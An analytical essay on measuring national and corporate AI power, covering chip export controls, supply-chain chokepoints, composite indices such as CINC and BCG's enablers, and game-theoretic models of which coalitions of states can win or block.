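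By November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong without Chinese import approval, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Since the H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, the chips in Hong Kong would have added about 20% to 40% to the 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e that China probably had at the end of 2025.

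The minimum rule applies to permissions as well as parts. If Washington allows 600,000 chips and Beijing allows 200,000, only 200,000 can enter legally. Beijing's restrictions leave Chinese companies with less computing power now, but they reduce reliance on American technology and leave more of the market to Chinese chipmakers. CNA cites a report that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference and keep the few approved H200s for training.

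The shortage did not stop Chinese AI development. Companies could still use their existing chips, buy Chinese ones, rent capacity abroad or turn to smugglers. But these alternatives were more expensive or less capable. An H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier.

Nvidia also lost business. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to almost nothing. Nvidia recovered some business in 2026, selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October, but on 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason, so it is unclear which actor's decision ended the shipments.

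Four years after the restrictions on advanced AI chips began in 2022, Huawei still produces only a few per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia, while Nexperia's Chinese unit apparently replaced its wafers within a year. A chokepoint in advanced chips therefore lasts much longer than one in simple chips, though perhaps not indefinitely. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows the Chinese company CXMT increasing its share of ordinary memory from 4 to 10 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Making ordinary memory builds some of the skills needed for high-bandwidth memory, though CXMT doesn't yet have a large share of that market.

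### Headquarters and factories

Anyone modelling states as players has to assign each supplier's position to a government. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. It credits a country with a position if a company headquartered there supplies the element or if the element is produced there.

Counting positions by company headquarters can give very different results from counting them by territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while Vietnam's territory accounts for four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control.

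The government of the country where a company is headquartered can order it to stop exporting its technology, or block its sale to a foreign buyer. But if the company's factories are abroad, their host governments can stop them from operating or shipping. Switzerland would need cooperation from other governments to use most of its nine positions.

A host government can close a factory or stop its products at the border, often faster than a court can intervene. But it may not be able to run the factory without foreign designs, machines and materials. Vietnam could therefore interrupt chip assembly on its territory more easily than it could take over the business. The owner might also move future orders elsewhere.

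Nexperia had its headquarters in the Netherlands and its largest assembly plant in China. Its parent company was also based in China, so under a third method, counting by ownership, the whole firm would count as China's. Each government could use part of the chain against the other, but neither could operate all of it.

Governments can also claim authority over foreign products because of what they contain or how they were made. In 2020 the United States began to require licences for chips made for Huawei with American technology, anywhere in the world, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. China made a similar claim based on materials with its 0.1 per cent rule. Counting headquarters and factories attributes TSMC's production to Taiwan but leaves out the United States' power to stop it.

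Whether governments have to cooperate to stop supply depends on whether the suppliers make the same product or different parts of one. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so Seoul could in principle stop 83 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but it would need Washington's help to stop Micron's share. ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands and makes their light sources in California, so either the Dutch or the American government could stop production alone if the machines need parts that only its country supplies.

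Another reason the number of positions is a poor measure of power is that making the only EUV machines counts the same as supplying something that dozens of other countries could provide.

### Whether rivals can see a chokepoint

Analysts publish TSMC's market share every quarter to a tenth of a per cent, but nobody publishes how long its customers could manage without it. That depends on their stocks of chips, the spare capacity of other factories, and how quickly engineers could adapt a design to a different production process. Companies often keep this information secret, and may not know all of it themselves.

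Epoch AI used input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other, to model the effects of a supply shock from Taiwan and of a break in trade. It estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. This is useful evidence about who depends on foreign chips, but records of past trade can't show how well buyers would improvise in a shortage.

Governments may overlook parts of the chain. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy and regulatory documents and found that a third of the 137 elements did not appear in any of them. Some of these may not matter much, but a government is unlikely to have arranged a substitute for an input it has not noticed.

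Suppliers and buyers also have reasons to mislead each other. A supplier that wants concessions benefits if its customers think they can't replace it. A customer benefits if the supplier thinks a replacement is nearly ready, which is one reason to treat the Chinese unit's account of its recovery with some caution.

A real interruption gives much better evidence of a supplier's power, but it also changes that power. After headquarters stopped supplying wafers to Nexperia's Chinese unit, the unit began looking for other sources. Once it had found some, headquarters could no longer do the same damage by stopping deliveries again.

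This uncertainty is worse for a balance-of-power model than a small error in counting chips, which often leaves the winning coalitions unchanged. Under the minimum rule, if the model omits one capable substitute, an actor can appear able to block everyone when it can't block anyone.

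## Composite scores of national and AI power

A composite score combines several sources of power into one number, though an actor may be strong in one and weak in another. For example, a laboratory can have plenty of chips but too few researchers, while a country with little of either can make a part that nobody else supplies. Political scientists have calculated such scores for states since the 1960s, and consultants and researchers have begun to do the same for AI.

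### The Composite Index of National Capability

The most widely used score is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). The Correlates of War Project calculates it from six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022.

For each component, the project divides a state's amount x by the world total X. It then averages the six shares:

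CINC = (x₁/X₁ + x₂/X₂ + … + x₆/X₆) / 6

Suppose two states, J and N, have these shares of the world total:

| Component | J | N |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 10% | 40% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 5% |
| Energy consumption | 25% | 15% |
| Iron and steel | 50% | 5% |
| Total population | 18% | 4% |
| Urban population | 19% | 6% |
| **Average (CINC)** | **22%** | **12.5%** |

J scores almost twice as high as N, although N spends four times as much on its armed forces. The real index has likewise put China well ahead of the United States in recent years. A state would score 1 only if it had all of the world's people, soldiers, steel and everything else the index counts. The highest score on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to *cow_nmc*, a documentation page for the research software package peacesciencer.

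Even equal weights set an exchange rate between components. The world has roughly 20 million soldiers and makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year. Since 1 per cent of either world total adds the same amount to a state's score, one soldier is worth about 95 tonnes of steel. In 2000 the world made about 850 million tonnes, so with a similar number of soldiers the rate was about 42 tonnes. The rate more than doubled because steel production grew, mostly in China, not because anyone decided that soldiers had become more valuable relative to steel. City dwellers also count twice, once in the total population and once in the urban population.

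Because the score is an average, a mistake in any component affects it. Version 3.0 of the data gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000, when the correct figure was about one million. Fixing this entry, one of some 72,000, lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Each component has a weight of one sixth, so the typo must have raised Russia's share of the world's military personnel by roughly 36 percentage points.

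The codebook for the index, the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), states that power and material capabilities are not identical. The project wanted indicators that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as they do now, which helps explain why the index includes steel but not computers. It left out geography because the effect of a mountain range or a sea depends on the opponent. It also left out the quality of political institutions, which it regards as affecting how well a state uses its capabilities. The project assumes that equal amounts of a component contribute equally, so the index counts a conscript with a rifle the same as a fighter pilot.

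CINC fits the arithmetic of the Niou–Ordeshook model very well because all states' scores add up to 1 every year and a coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores. But this results from how the project calculates the index, which doesn't measure how well allies fight together. Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay argue that a coalition's strength is not simply the sum of its members' capabilities. According to *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, a summary of their work, partners may leave the fighting to each other or compete among themselves, so a coalition's strength depends on how much effort each partner has reason to make.

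### How well the index predicts disputes

Researchers usually compare two states by their capability ratio, which is one state's CINC divided by the sum of both. For J against N, it is 22/34.5, or about 0.64.

In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Using outcomes from a second Correlates of War dataset, they found the ratio was "barely better than random guessing".

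They then built a better predictor from the same underlying data. Kenkel and Carroll's *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* describes the main steps. They filled in missing values by multiple imputation, which creates several plausible versions of the dataset so that the results reflect uncertainty about the missing values. They then trained an ensemble, a combination of several machine-learning models, on these versions, using the components as separate predictors instead of averaging them. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates how a dispute between two given states would end.

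The DOE score improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the capability ratio did when predicting the outcomes of disputes. The ratio's improvement was very small, so the DOE score could still have predicted many disputes wrongly.

The ratio and the DOE score use the same information, so most of the difference must come from how they combine it. The ratio gives soldiers and steel the same weight in every dispute. A machine-learning model can learn that extra soldiers help a state only if it also spends enough to equip them, or that population should count for less than the one sixth it gets in the ratio.

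This test is hard for any measure of total capability. A state that expects to lose badly may give in before a dispute starts, which removes some of the easiest cases from the data. States also commit very little of their strength to minor disputes, such as a quarrel over fishing boats. The capability ratio might therefore better predict the outcomes of long wars in which both sides mobilise everything. But the DOE score did much better on the same disputes, so these difficulties can't fully explain the ratio's poor performance.

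Carroll and Kenkel also repeated 18 published analyses that had used a standard measure of power as a control variable. Replacing that measure with the DOE score usually improved the fit, both on the data used to estimate the models and on data held back. In a separate replication, using the DOE score reversed a finding about bargaining and war. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits from the existing arrangement had most of the power.

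*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares many measures of power and concludes that they all correlate strongly and that switching between them is unlikely to make a massive difference. In its own example, research design has a larger effect than the choice of measure. Stronger states appear more aggressive when the analysis looks at which state in a pair starts a fight, but more unequal pairs appear more peaceful when it looks only at whether the pair fights. In both versions, changing the power ratio has a negligible effect on the predicted chance of conflict.

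A high correlation between two measures is reassuring for someone who studies thousands of pairs of states, but less so for someone who wants to find winning coalitions. Any sensible measure puts the United States far above Tonga, and many comparisons like this produce a high correlation. Winning coalitions depend mostly on the few largest actors and on which groups of them reach half of the total, and two highly correlated measures can easily differ on these.

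The DOE score can't simply replace CINC in the Niou–Ordeshook model either, because it describes a pair of states rather than a single state. It is closer to p in Powell's model, the probability that the first state in a pair would win a war against the second. Such probabilities may not rank states consistently. State A could be likely to beat B, and B likely to beat C, while C is likely to beat A. No list that gives each state a single amount of power can reproduce that pattern.

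Carroll and Kenkel could learn from nearly two centuries of disputes between states, but a more immediate obstacle for AI is that nobody has a comparable record of contests decided by chips, models or researchers.

### Wealth after costs

In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries. Both measures count what a country produces but do not deduct what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. A country of a billion farmers may have a large economy but little left over to use against a rival.

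Beckley proposed measuring a country's power by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per person. GDP represents the size of the country's resources, and GDP per person represents how efficiently it produces them, which he used as a rough guide to how much remains after costs. He reported that this net measure predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross measures did. It also improved the fit of most of the published studies in which he tried it.

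Beckley's formula gives the United States a much larger lead over China than GDP alone does. In 2024 American GDP was about $29 trillion, or $86,000 a person, and Chinese GDP was about $19 trillion, or $13,000 a person. The United States is ahead by about 1.5 to 1 in GDP and by about 10 to 1 in Beckley's product. Much of that lead comes from converting Chinese GDP to dollars at the market exchange rate. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its GDP was about $38 trillion, or $27,000 a person, and the American lead in the product falls to about 2.4 to 1. The choice of measure has a large effect because GDP appears twice in the formula.

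Beckley's product also gives odd results when countries combine. Suppose a rich country has 100 million people and a GDP of $10 trillion, and a poor one has a billion people and the same GDP. With GDP in trillions and GDP per person in thousands, the rich country scores 10 × 100 = 1,000 and the poor one scores 10 × 10 = 100. If the rich country conquered the poor one and nothing else changed, it would have a GDP of $20 trillion and 1.1 billion people, or about $18,200 a person, and its score would fall from 1,000 to 364.

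This could be quite realistic, since an occupier has to govern the people it conquers. But it contradicts A6, under which the winner of a war always gains the loser's full holding. In an alliance, each government still pays its own costs, so adding the two scores to get 1,100 makes more sense. So the right way to combine the scores depends on whether the countries merge or only cooperate.

*The Balance of Power and War* describes a newer measure that deducts the costs directly. Surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, is GDP minus the minimum needed to keep the population alive. If that minimum is $1,000 a person, the rich country has a surplus of $9.9 trillion and the poor one has $9 trillion. The measure is additive, so together they have $18.9 trillion whether they merge or ally. But it treats the two countries as nearly equal, while Beckley's product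 makes the rich one ten times as strong.

### Whether power has a common currency

In 1979 the political scientist David Baldwin disputed the assumption behind all of these measures that one ranking of states is useful for every kind of contest. People can exchange money for almost anything at a known price, but power resources have no such market. In one of his examples, a country that can deter a nuclear attack will have trouble converting that ability into leadership of the developing world.

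Baldwin compared listing power resources in general to asking what makes a good hand of cards without specifying the game. He thought analysts should first specify who is trying to get whom to do what, then ask which resources would help.

The importance of each AI resource also depends on the goal. Chips matter most for automating an economy, while an excellent model is most useful for finding flaws in a rival's software, and control of memory supplies is most useful for delaying a rival's new data centres. If three actors each held a different one of these resources, they could rank in a different order for each goal.

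Robert Art, another political scientist, replied in the 1990s that Baldwin had underestimated how much military force helps states on other issues. He said it can help through spillover, as when a state that protects its allies from attack also makes it safer for them to trade and invest. It can also help through linkage, in which a government deliberately uses its strength on one issue to get a concession on another. Art agreed that force is less fungible than money, but thought it fungible enough to help with much more than fighting.

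The rare-earth dispute of 2025 fits Art's account of linkage well, because China used its position in one supply chain to win a concession on a different kind of trade.

Art is more convincing on whether power resources ever carry over. But a composite score also needs the rate at which they carry over, and Baldwin's objection still applies to that. China's threat may achieve less next time if American manufacturers have built up stocks, or more if a factory shortage makes them desperate. Art's examples justify listing supply positions as power resources, but they don't show how much weight a position should have.

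### What a weighted sum assumes

Most composite scores are weighted sums. If an actor has amounts x₁, x₂ and so on of several resources, its score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each w is a fixed weight. CINC has this form for any one year, with weights that depend on the world totals.

In a weighted sum, more of one resource can always make up for a shortage of another at a fixed rate. Suppose a score gives one point for every thousand chips and one for every ten researchers. An actor that loses a thousand chips can restore its score by hiring ten researchers. That exchange might be about right for a laboratory with a million chips, but a laboratory that had only a thousand would keep the same score even though it could no longer train a model.

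Other formulas penalise an imbalance. Suppose one actor has 90 units of compute and 10 of research staff, while another has 50 of each. With equal weights, the average is 50 for both. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 30 for the first actor and 50 for the second. The minimum rule, which suited chip production, gives 10 and 50.

But these formulas are not additive. If one actor has 90 units of compute and 10 of staff, and another has 10 and 90, each has a geometric mean of 30, for a total of 60. If they ally, they have 100 units of each resource and a geometric mean of 100. The alliance scores higher than the two separate scores combined because each actor supplies the resource the other is short of.

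A modeller can't avoid this conflict by finding a cleverer formula. Suppose a coalition can pool all its resources, more of a resource never lowers the score, and the coalition's score must always equal the sum of its members' scores. A new member who brings only ten researchers must then add the same number of points to every coalition, whether it has a million chips or none. The same holds for each resource, so the score must be a weighted sum of the resources. A modeller who uses a single additive score in a balance-of-power model therefore accepts fixed exchange rates between resources.

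Fixed weights may cause little error when comparing actors with similar mixes of resources, because a smooth relationship between resources and power is close to linear over a small range. Weights that suit one large American laboratory may therefore suit another. They are much less reliable for comparing a laboratory with a Gulf state that has plenty of capital but few researchers.

### BCG's six enablers

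The consulting firm BCG compares countries on six "enablers" of AI supply: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. It measures these enablers with 19 indicators, including venture capital, patents and the waiting time for a grid connection. For most indicators, the leading country scores 1 and the others score in proportion to it. BCG then averages the scores within each enabler.

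Averaging gives an indicator more weight when its enabler has fewer indicators. Intellectual property has six indicators and compute has two, so the number of patents counts for a sixth of its enabler's score and data-centre capacity counts for half. BCG's method does not include a total across the six enablers, but in a simple average of them, data-centre capacity would count for a twelfth and the number of patents for a thirty-sixth.

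BCG's compute score averages two indicators, so a country with no data centres can score almost as high as China. The first indicator is total data-centre capacity, which is just over 50 gigawatts in the United States and 31 in China, so China scores about 0.62. The second is access to advanced chips. A country scores 1 if it faces no formal barriers, and 0.75 or 0.5 if it faces export controls. If China gets 0.5, its compute score is (0.62 + 0.5)/2, or 0.56. A country with unrestricted access and no data centres would score (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5.

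The total capacity also includes data centres that do no AI work. BCG uses the total because it found no internationally comparable figures for AI computing alone. It does cite an analysis by the research group Exponential View that puts American AI computing power at eight times China's. With that figure, China's first indicator would be 0.125 and its compute score about 0.31, well below the score of the country with no data centres.

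A weighted sum produces this result because permission to buy chips can make up for not having any. BCG avoids the problem in its data score by multiplying the two indicators, the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions and their affordability. A country with no subscriptions scores zero for data, however cheap they are. Multiplying would not quite suit compute either, since a country under export controls can still use the chips it already owns.

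BCG chose the indicators it considered most critical for developing AI, but describes no test of the scores against later events. It published an earlier comparison in 2024, so someone could check whether the countries that scored best in it had the best models or the fastest-growing AI industries in 2026. The check would have to leave out the indicators for model capability and the number of notable models, which are part of BCG's intellectual-property score, because otherwise the check would partly use the quality of a country's models to predict their later quality.

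### The AI Power Disparity Index

In 2025, a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a very different measure, the AI Power Disparity Index. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, under which one actor has power over another if it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. This is close to Baldwin's view, and the proposal cites him in arguing against reducing power to resources or to one number.

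The index would describe each relationship between two actors along six dimensions. When the United States restricts Nvidia's sales to China, for example, the government's legal authority over exports is the base of its power, and the licence requirement is the means. The scope is the behaviour the government can affect, which here is Nvidia's choice of customers. The degree is how much the requirement changes the probability that Nvidia sells to a Chinese company. The last two dimensions are the cost to the government of imposing the requirement and the cost to Nvidia of complying.

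The proposal begins with four groups (academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments) and allows a later version to divide them into individual companies and agencies. That version would need a lot of data. Ten actors have 90 relationships, since each can have power over the other nine, and describing each relationship on six dimensions would take 540 entries.

The index has no weights yet. The recommended way to set them is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds until the answers settle. The experts would come from all four groups. Anonymity should keep a famous scientist or a large company from dominating, but the experts could still agree on a poor set of weights. Some of them would work for companies whose power the index is supposed to expose.

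Nobody can test the index against outcomes until it has numbers. Even then, it would not produce amounts of power that a balance-of-power model could add up. For example, it would be meaningless to add ASML's power over TSMC to TSMC's power over Nvidia, although both might help explain who could stop Nvidia's production.

### The AI Power Atlas

The AI Power Atlas, an online map of about 20 countries, scores countries separately on six "levers" instead of combining them into one score. The levers are compute, model capability, talent, data and digital infrastructure, industrial adoption, and governance or strategic autonomy. According to *New Tool for Researching AI Power Balance Across Countries*, the announcement by its creator, each score is a range with a confidence level and a short reason. The map also shows which countries depend on others for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment,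 energy and frontier models.

Where the public evidence is too thin, the Atlas gives "unknown" instead of zero. This is sensible because, in a simple average of six levers, counting a lever as zero when its true score is 0.9 would lower a country's result by 0.15, which could easily change its rank.

The Atlas has no weights between its levers, but scoring each lever still requires judgement, such as how much a country's cables and data centres count relative to its datasets. The creator calls the Atlas an early prototype with a hand-curated dataset, and the announcement contains no mention of testing the scores against outcomes.

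When the levers are separate and unweighted, one country is clearly ahead of another only if it leads or ties on all six. If the six rankings were unrelated, this would happen for only about one pair of countries in 32. The true share is probably higher, because rich countries tend to do well on several levers. But the ranges overlap for some countries, which makes other comparisons uncertain.

The same rule would apply to coalitions if their members' scores could be added. A coalition that led its opponents on every lever would win under any positive weights. If each side led on some levers, the winner would depend on the weights. The Atlas's creator left these out, so a user who needed an answer would have to choose them.

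## Which coalitions can block under each measure

None of the candidate power resources passes all four tests cleanly, and a coalition's members combine them in different ways:

| Resource | Additive | Transferable | Conserved | Observable | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Nearly, for many copies of a model; less for one training run | Yes, over months | Yes, though the total grows | Roughly; worst for China | Sum |
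| Model weights | No | In minutes, but only as a whole file | No | Released models only | Maximum |
| Researchers | Partly | Only if they agree to move | Labour yes, knowledge no | Headcount, not quality | Sum, or minimum across skills |
| Data | Only where holdings don't overlap | Yes, by copying | No | Hardly | Union |
| Capital | Yes, after cancelling cross-holdings | Within a day | Cash yes, market value no | Well for listed companies | Sum |
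| Supply-chain position | Only within one step | Hardly | No | Market share, not replaceability | Minimum |

To determine which coalitions can block, a modeller has to choose a resource and a blocking rule, and often has to combine several resources. These choices can completely change the result even if every actor's holdings stay the same.

### One set of holdings, three results

Suppose three actors hold these percentages of the world's installed compute, frontier models and chip fabrication:

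| Actor | Compute | Models | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 70 |

With equal weights, A scores 53.3, C scores 28.3 and B scores 18.3. A has more than half and wins alone, so B and C are both inessential.

If fabrication gets half of the weight and the other two resources get a quarter each, A scores 42.5, C scores 38.75 and B scores 18.75. Any two actors now win together, and all three are essential. This change happens when the weight on fabrication passes about 38 per cent. Above 68 per cent, C wins alone.

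A third possible rule is that a coalition needs a majority of every resource to win. A and C together have 80 per cent of the compute, 85 per cent of the models and 80 per cent of the fabrication, so they win. A and B lose because they have only 30 per cent of the fabrication, and B and C lose because they have only 30 per cent of the compute. A and C can therefore each block alone, and B never affects whether a coalition wins.

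Each rule suits a different contest. If A only wants to run its models on the chips it already has, fabrication hardly matters, so even equal weights give it too much importance. If the contest lasts ten years and A has to replace its chips several times, a rule that requires a majority of fabrication is more realistic.

### Games that need several majorities

In game theory, a simple game is a set of players and a list of winning coalitions, where adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. In a weighted majority game, each player has one weight, and a coalition wins if its members' combined weight reaches a fixed threshold. The additive model is a weighted majority game. *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (2019) defines the intersection of several games as the game whose winning coalitions are those that win in all of them. Requiring a coalition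 to hold a majority of every resource gives such an intersection.

A single list of weights can sometimes reproduce an intersection. In the three-actor example, weights of 50 for A, 0 for B and 50 for C give the right winning coalitions, but B's weight of 0 does not reflect its fifth of the world's compute.

In other cases, no set of weights reproduces the winning coalitions. Suppose K1, K2 and K3 each have a third of the world's compute, F1, F2 and F3 each have a third of its fabrication, and a coalition needs two actors from each group to win. Then K1, K2, F1 and F2 win together, and so do K1, K3, F1 and F3. If K2 and F3 swap places, the first coalition has only one K and the second only one F, so both lose. But the swap doesn't change the two coalitions' combined weight, so if both reached the threshold before it, at least one must still reach it afterwards, whatever the weights are. *A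 Three-Dimensional Voting System in Hong Kong* (2014) describes this test and shows that the voting system of Hong Kong's legislature is not a weighted majority game.

The dimension of a simple game is the smallest number of weighted games whose intersection reproduces it. According to *Growth of Dimension in Complete Simple Games* (2016), the United States federal system and the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution both have dimension two. The Council of the European Union had dimension three under its old rules and has at least seven under its present ones, even though the present rule is short. A proposal passes if 55 per cent of the member states support it and they contain 65 per cent of the population, or if no more than three states oppose it. The dimension is high because of the "or", and three weighted games are enough if the modeller may join them with "or" as well as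 "and".

Chip production has the same mixed form. A coalition may need lithography machines from one country and memory from either of two others. A single score for each state would not show which suppliers have substitutes.

A coalition can block if the actors outside it cannot win. *Dimension and codimension of simple games* (2016) notes that applying this rule to an intersection of weighted games gives a union of the same number of games. So if winning takes a majority of every resource, half of any one resource is enough to block. In the three-actor example, two of the eight coalitions can win and six can block. In the additive model without ties, four coalitions can win, and the same four can block.

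### Survival when resources can't be summed or transferred

By Niou and Ordeshook's theorem, all actors survive if and only if all are essential. Part of the argument is that a threatened actor can give resources to one attacker until that attacker has exactly half of the total. When winning takes a majority of every resource, A and C don't need to do this, because no coalition can win without them. B can't protect itself this way, because even if it gave A all of its fabrication, A would have only 30 per cent of the total fabrication.

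The argument is also weaker for essential actors that can't block alone. In the original model, an attacker that passes half can defeat its own ally next, so the ally is reluctant to help. But if K1 passed half of the world's compute, it still couldn't defeat anyone without fabrication. K2 would have less to fear from joining K1 in an attack, and K3 would be less protected as a result, so being essential may no longer be enough to survive.

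An actor whose resource can't be transferred has nothing to offer an attacker. Attackers gain no units by defeating it, but they can still increase their share of the total by destroying its units. In the five-actor example, suppose V and W destroy Z's 40 units. The total falls from 300 to 260, and V's 120 is still less than half. If they then destroy Y's 40 as well, the total falls to 220 and V has a majority without gaining any units. W therefore has a good reason to stop after the first attack, but this doesn't help Z, which has already lost its units.

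*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) analyses a model close to this one. Each actor has a fixed amount of power that no one can transfer or capture. A coalition with a majority can expel everyone else, and then a majority within it can expel more members. Those who remain divide a prize in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so an actor joins only if it expects to survive the later rounds.

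If three actors have 100 units each, any two can safely expel the third, because neither can then defeat the other. If they have 100, 101 and 102 units, the weaker member of any pair foresees that the stronger would expel it next, so it refuses to join and all three actors survive. A one per cent error in measuring power can therefore change the prediction from one expulsion to none.

Exact equality is a special case, however. Acemoglu and his co-authors also show that, outside such cases, sufficiently small changes in power leave the ruling coalition the same. How small depends on the holdings. In their model, if several safe coalitions could win, the one with the least total power forms because its members get the largest shares. For the estimated compute of the five American laboratories, this rule would give a coalition of DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. If DeepMind had 2 per cent more compute,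 it could expel both partners, so that coalition would no longer be safe and one with Anthropic in Meta's place would form instead. The uncertainty in DeepMind's figure is many times larger than 2 per cent. Expulsion here could only mean something like exclusion from a joint project, but the example shows that real estimates can fall very near the point where the predicted coalition changes.

More power can also be a disadvantage in this model. If four actors have 3, 4, 5 and 10 units, the three smaller ones expel the strongest. The strongest has more than any two of the others combined, so no pair would be safe with it, while the three smaller actors are safe with each other. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an actor in this position might want to give up weapons. In Niou and Ordeshook's example, by contrast, V received a gift of 30 units because of its size.

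### The threshold

All these results use a threshold of one half. If winning takes more than a share q of the total R, a coalition C can block when r(C) ≥ (1 − q)R. The higher the threshold, the less a coalition needs in order to block.

The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund. It can't pass anything alone, but the most important decisions, such as changes to members' quotas, need 85 per cent of the votes. Any member or group with more than 15 per cent can block them, so the United States has a veto.

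The threshold also determines who can block when power is measured by the compute each country hosts. The United States hosts 72 per cent of the total, so it wins alone at a threshold of one half. If it took three quarters of the world's compute to dominate the rest, the other countries could block the United States with their 28 per cent, but only if China joined them. At a threshold of 85 per cent, they could block it without China, because they would still host about 18 per cent. Nobody has measured the threshold for a contest over AI, and it may differ between, say, a cyber conflict and a race to automate research. A treaty could set one, for example by giving states weighted votes on large training runs.

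A higher threshold doesn't always protect more actors. With holdings of 100, 101 and 102 units, all three actors survive in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model when the threshold is one half. At 60 per cent, any pair holds about two thirds of the total, so it can still expel the third actor. Neither member of the pair would then have 60 per cent of what remains, so neither could expel the other, and the third actor is in danger.

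### Blocking by withholding an input

An actor can block its rivals by holding a large enough share of the resource to outweigh them, or by withholding an input they need. Outweighing works against any rival, but withholding works only against those that lack a substitute. Withholding also usually takes effect slowly, because rivals keep what they already have, and it doesn't increase the actor's own power to win.

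The American limits of November 2026 on renting out chips abroad are an attempt at withholding. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its compute through remote access, including about a third, or some 1.2 million H100e, of the compute that Chinese developers could use to train the most advanced models. If the United States fully enforced the rule, China could lose much of this remote compute without the United States gaining any chips. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The estimate is also uncertain, since in April, before revising its model, ChinaTalk put remote access at more than a third of all Chinese compute.

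The Dutch company ASML is another case. Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that it does not ship its EUV machines to China but still sells some less advanced ones there. China's SMIC can make AI chips with older machines, but Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that only 26 per cent of the chips from its 7-nanometre process are usable, against 90 per cent at TSMC. For chips of the same size, SMIC would have to make about three and a half times as many to get the same number of working ones. Withholding EUV machines has therefore made Chinese production much more expensive without stopping it.

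A supplier may also be unable to cut off a particular customer. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that TSMC is within the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Taiwan also relies on American support for its defence. Taiwan could stop American companies from getting chips, but it would risk losing that equipment and American protection. It can much more easily withhold chips from China, and has already done so under American rules.

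China supplies too little to American chipmakers to outweigh their other suppliers, but it might still block them by withholding rare earths. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China provides a little more than 5 per cent of the chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors.

### Seven players under four measures

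The players are now the main states: the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, and a group of other middle powers that includes the rest of the European Union, Britain, Canada, India and the Gulf states. Seven players can form 128 coalitions, counting the empty one.

The United States wins alone when power is measured by hosted compute, and its lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from Epoch AI's import data that the United States acquired 78 per cent of the new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the compute, because many of its chips are slower. The winning coalitions are the same with either figure.

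Counting data centres would change the result. The Asset's *AI rewires trade* puts 5,427 of them in the United States, 45 per cent of the world's total. According to Stanford HAI, no other country has a tenth as many. The United States would then need about 600 more for a majority, which would probably take two partners. This is a bad measure of AI power, since many data centres have no AI chips, but the figure is easy to find and sounds reasonable.

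The United States also wins alone when power is measured by private investment. Live Trading News reports AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but warns that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. The other five players together would need to have invested more than $273 billion to deny the United States a majority. But crediting this money to the American state assumes that Washington can direct it. Segal estimates that the government itself spent only about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

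The best model is American too, so the United States wins under the maximum rule. Its lead may be small in practice. Live Trading News reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, which implies that people would prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. The United States has a clearer lead in the number of notable models. For 2024, Segal gives 40 for the United States, 15 for China and three for Europe.

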